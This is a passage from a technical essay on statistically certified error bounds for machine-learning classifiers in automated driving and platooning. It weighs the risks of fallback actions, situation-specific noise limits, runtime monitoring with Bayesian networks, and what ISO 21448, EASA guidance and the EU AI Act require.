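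The error rate that matters depends on how the operator uses the limit. Suppose the region contains 40% of all braking events and has a joint error rate of 1%. If the operator plans speeds and gaps so that every event falls inside the region, the in-region error rate applies to every event, and up to 2.5% of events (1% divided by 40%) will be missed hazards. This assumes that the mix of events inside the region stays the same.

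A small region triggers the fallback action more often, and that action carries its own risk. In the platoon trial by Carlevaro and colleagues, the best support vector machine at ε = 0.01 left at least about 60% of harmless braking events outside the region. Hard braking in all those events could cause injuries or rear-end collisions with traffic behind the platoon.

Suppose the gate triggers the fallback in 60% of events, and one fallback in 2,000 causes an accident. At six events an hour, fallbacks cause 1.8 accidents per 1,000 hours and missed hazards cause 0.6, for a total of 2.4. Tightening ε to 0.001 reduces the accidents from missed hazards to 0.06. If it also makes the gate trigger the fallback in 90% of events, fallbacks cause 2.7 accidents and the total rises to almost 2.8. In this example, the stricter certificate makes the platoon less safe. It would reduce total accidents only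 if fewer than about one fallback in 3,300 caused an accident. A gentler fallback, such as opening the gap before the leader has to brake, might be that safe.

### Different limits for different situations

One limit for all situations can be too strict in some and too loose in others. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this in *When and How Severely* with Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving clips, each under eight artificial disturbances in turn (four strengths of image noise, two densities of fog, darkening and brightening), for a total of 15,968 pairs of clip and disturbance.

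The noise limit for each type of situation was the strongest tested noise at which the average path error stayed less than 15% above its value on clean images. The tested strengths were 10, 30, 50 and 70. The limit for all clips together was 50. In four of the six types of situation with at least 30 clips, the error stayed below the 15% threshold even at 70.

| Situation | Clips | Noise limit | Large deviations when the explanation changed |
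|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |

The last column measures severity. The disturbance changed the model's written explanation in 5,443 of the 15,968 pairs, and in those pairs the planned path moved much further from the original than in the rest. Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted these path changes into six bands with a statistical clustering method. The two highest bands, with average distances of 76 and 124 metres on their measure, count as large deviations. Stop signals have a loose noise limit, but their share of large deviations is about four times that of lane keeping. The researchers therefore propose recording both the noise limit and the share of large deviations for every situation.

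They explain that mistakes at intersections and stop signals are rare but large, because noise seldom hides a traffic light and a wrong decision to stop or go changes the whole path. Their counts only partly support this. Large deviations were more than three times as common in both situations as in lane keeping, making up about 3.1% of all pairs at intersections, 2.9% at stop signals and 0.8% in lane keeping. But noise and the other disturbances changed the explanation more often at intersections (36% of pairs) than in lane keeping (26%).

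The limits are also less certain than they look as single figures. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly resampled the clips, the limit for stop signals was 70 in only 56% of the samples, and the 95% interval for lane keeping ran from 10 to 70. A deviation in the planned path is only a proxy for danger, since the data contain no collisions. None of the limits has a guaranteed error rate or a δ.

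The study shows a gap in a certificate based on counts, because a missed scrape and a missed high-speed crash count equally toward the joint error rate. A safety case that multiplies this rate by one average severity may therefore understate the risk at intersections. An engineer could calibrate each situation separately and set a smaller ε where mistakes are likely to be severe.

### Combining the classifier with other evidence while driving

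A certificate gives the same error rate for every journey, even though the evidence about danger changes from moment to moment. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) combines such evidence in a simulated platoon using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables whose probabilities change as new observations arrive.

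A neural network reads speed-limit signs from camera images. A separate method, SafeML, compares the colours of each image with those of training images of the predicted sign and flags the reading as unreliable when the difference is statistically significant. The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the neighbouring vehicle and the quality of the distance sensors. It then assigns probabilities to six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". The last state requires a fallback mode, such as a simpler form of cruise control.

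Without SafeML, "fully safe" was the most likely state, at 42%, in two of three cases with a misread sign. The researchers report ten cases with SafeML, eight of which were flagged. In all eight, "critical ML failure" was the most likely state, with a probability of 54% in six and 42% in two. In the 54% case that the researchers discuss in detail, the speed and distance readings alone would not have triggered the fallback.

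But in two of the eight flagged cases, the network had read the sign correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues regard these false alarms as harmless because the fallback doesn't disrupt driving, but frequent fallbacks would reduce the benefit of the platoon. They concentrated on misread signs, so the trial can't show how often SafeML flags ordinary signs. They also acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses errors.

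The 54% probability depends on the conditional probabilities that the designers put into the network and is not a measured failure rate. The network also continues to compare the vehicle's speed with a sign reading after SafeML has flagged that reading. As a result, with the same flagged reading of 80 km/h, the probability of "critical ML failure" was 54% at a speed of 40 km/h and 42% at 90 km/h.

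A certificate could replace one of the designers' assumptions with a bound based on outcomes. The bound would have to cover the same images as the assumption it replaces in the network. A bound on missed hazards over all images doesn't apply to the images that SafeML leaves unflagged, so an engineer would need to count errors among those separately.

### What standards and law ask for

For road vehicles, the older standard ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. A classifier that misses a hazard while working as designed has no fault in this sense. ISO 21448 covers these cases, called functional insufficiencies. According to Salako and Muhammad, it provides a framework for arguing that they pose no unreasonable risk, and calls for design, verification and validation measures as well as activities during operation. They describe ISO/PAS 8800 as guidance that adapts both standards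 and helps build convincing safety claims for AI in vehicles.

A certified error rate could support the part of an ISO 21448 argument that deals with residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. Priyadershi and Frtunikj link their noise limits and severity rates to particular clauses, including Clause 6.5 on accepting residual risk. They made these links themselves, and they call the analysis exploratory, not a compliance procedure. They leave open how to derive an acceptable severity rate from the risk that society will tolerate. Neither study presents a statistical certificate as sufficient on its own for either of the two standards.

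The European aviation guidance comes closest to the mathematics of a certified region. EASA asks applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the difference between a model's error during development and its error in operation. The bound has the form

Pr{difference < ε} > 1 - δ,

with the probability taken over possible data sets. Here ε limits the difference between two error rates. If the error is 0.4% in development and the difference at most 0.1 percentage points, the error in operation is at most 0.5%. A safety-region certificate bounds the operational error directly.

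EASA notes that bounds based on a model's complexity are often too loose for large neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data. It lets applicants get bounds from the testing phase instead, which requires a large separate test set. Calibration on held-out cases follows the same principle. When a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA also wants performance measures that give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure occurs. It warns that errors obtained this way are averages.

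Several of its other requests match the assumptions behind the certificate. The data should be representative and independently sampled, and the test set should share no data with the training set. If disappointing test results lead to changes in the model, the applicant may need a new test set. In operation, the applicant should record data that show whether the design assumptions still hold.

EASA's guidance does not accept the certificate as sufficient evidence. EASA describes the methods in the guidance as "anticipated" means of compliance and acknowledges that linking probabilities in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. For now, it excludes machine-learning components from the two highest levels of criticality for airborne equipment, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also excludes systems that continue to learn in operation.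 According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), existing aviation standards are insufficient for developing AI-based systems, and EASA is still working on its guidance framework with other stakeholders.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. A certified ε could serve as such a threshold, but the Act sets no numerical error rate and doesn't name any statistical method as sufficient.

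In aviation, these requirements take effect through separate rules, which are still in preparation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that the consultation opened in November 2025 and that a second proposal, due in 2026, would adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published a proposed third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, including operations without a human user present. Comments are due by 12 August 2026.

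### How much weight the certificate can bear

The best reason to rely on a certificate is that it ties the safety case to observed outcomes. New data can refute the claim that the joint error rate is at most 0.01%, whereas experts can disagree indefinitely about whether a neural network is "reliable enough". The assessor can also use the bound directly to calculate accidents per hour, and would otherwise have to guess a figure.

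The most serious objection is that δ covers only the least worrying way the bound can fail. If an engineer is 95% sure that the calibration data represent the road, the certificate supports a confidence of about 95%, whether δ is one in a thousand or one in a million. Severe accidents also tend to involve unusual conditions, and a calibration set contains few or no examples of these. A manager who sees a very small δ on the front page of a safety case might think these questions have been settled.

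This objection rules out the certificate as the only evidence for a system that can kill people. It is less damaging when the certificate supports one claim among several, which is how Salako and Muhammad propose to use numerical claims about classifiers. Even then, the safety case may depend mostly on other evidence. With ε = 0.0001, the braking gate meets the target of one collision in 10 million hours only if the backup fails on at most one in 6,000 of the hazards the gate misses. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to see the backup catch about 18,000 missed hazards without a failure. At the certified rate, the platoons would need at least 180 million braking events to produce that many, so engineers would have to test the backup on staged hazards and explain why these resemble real ones.
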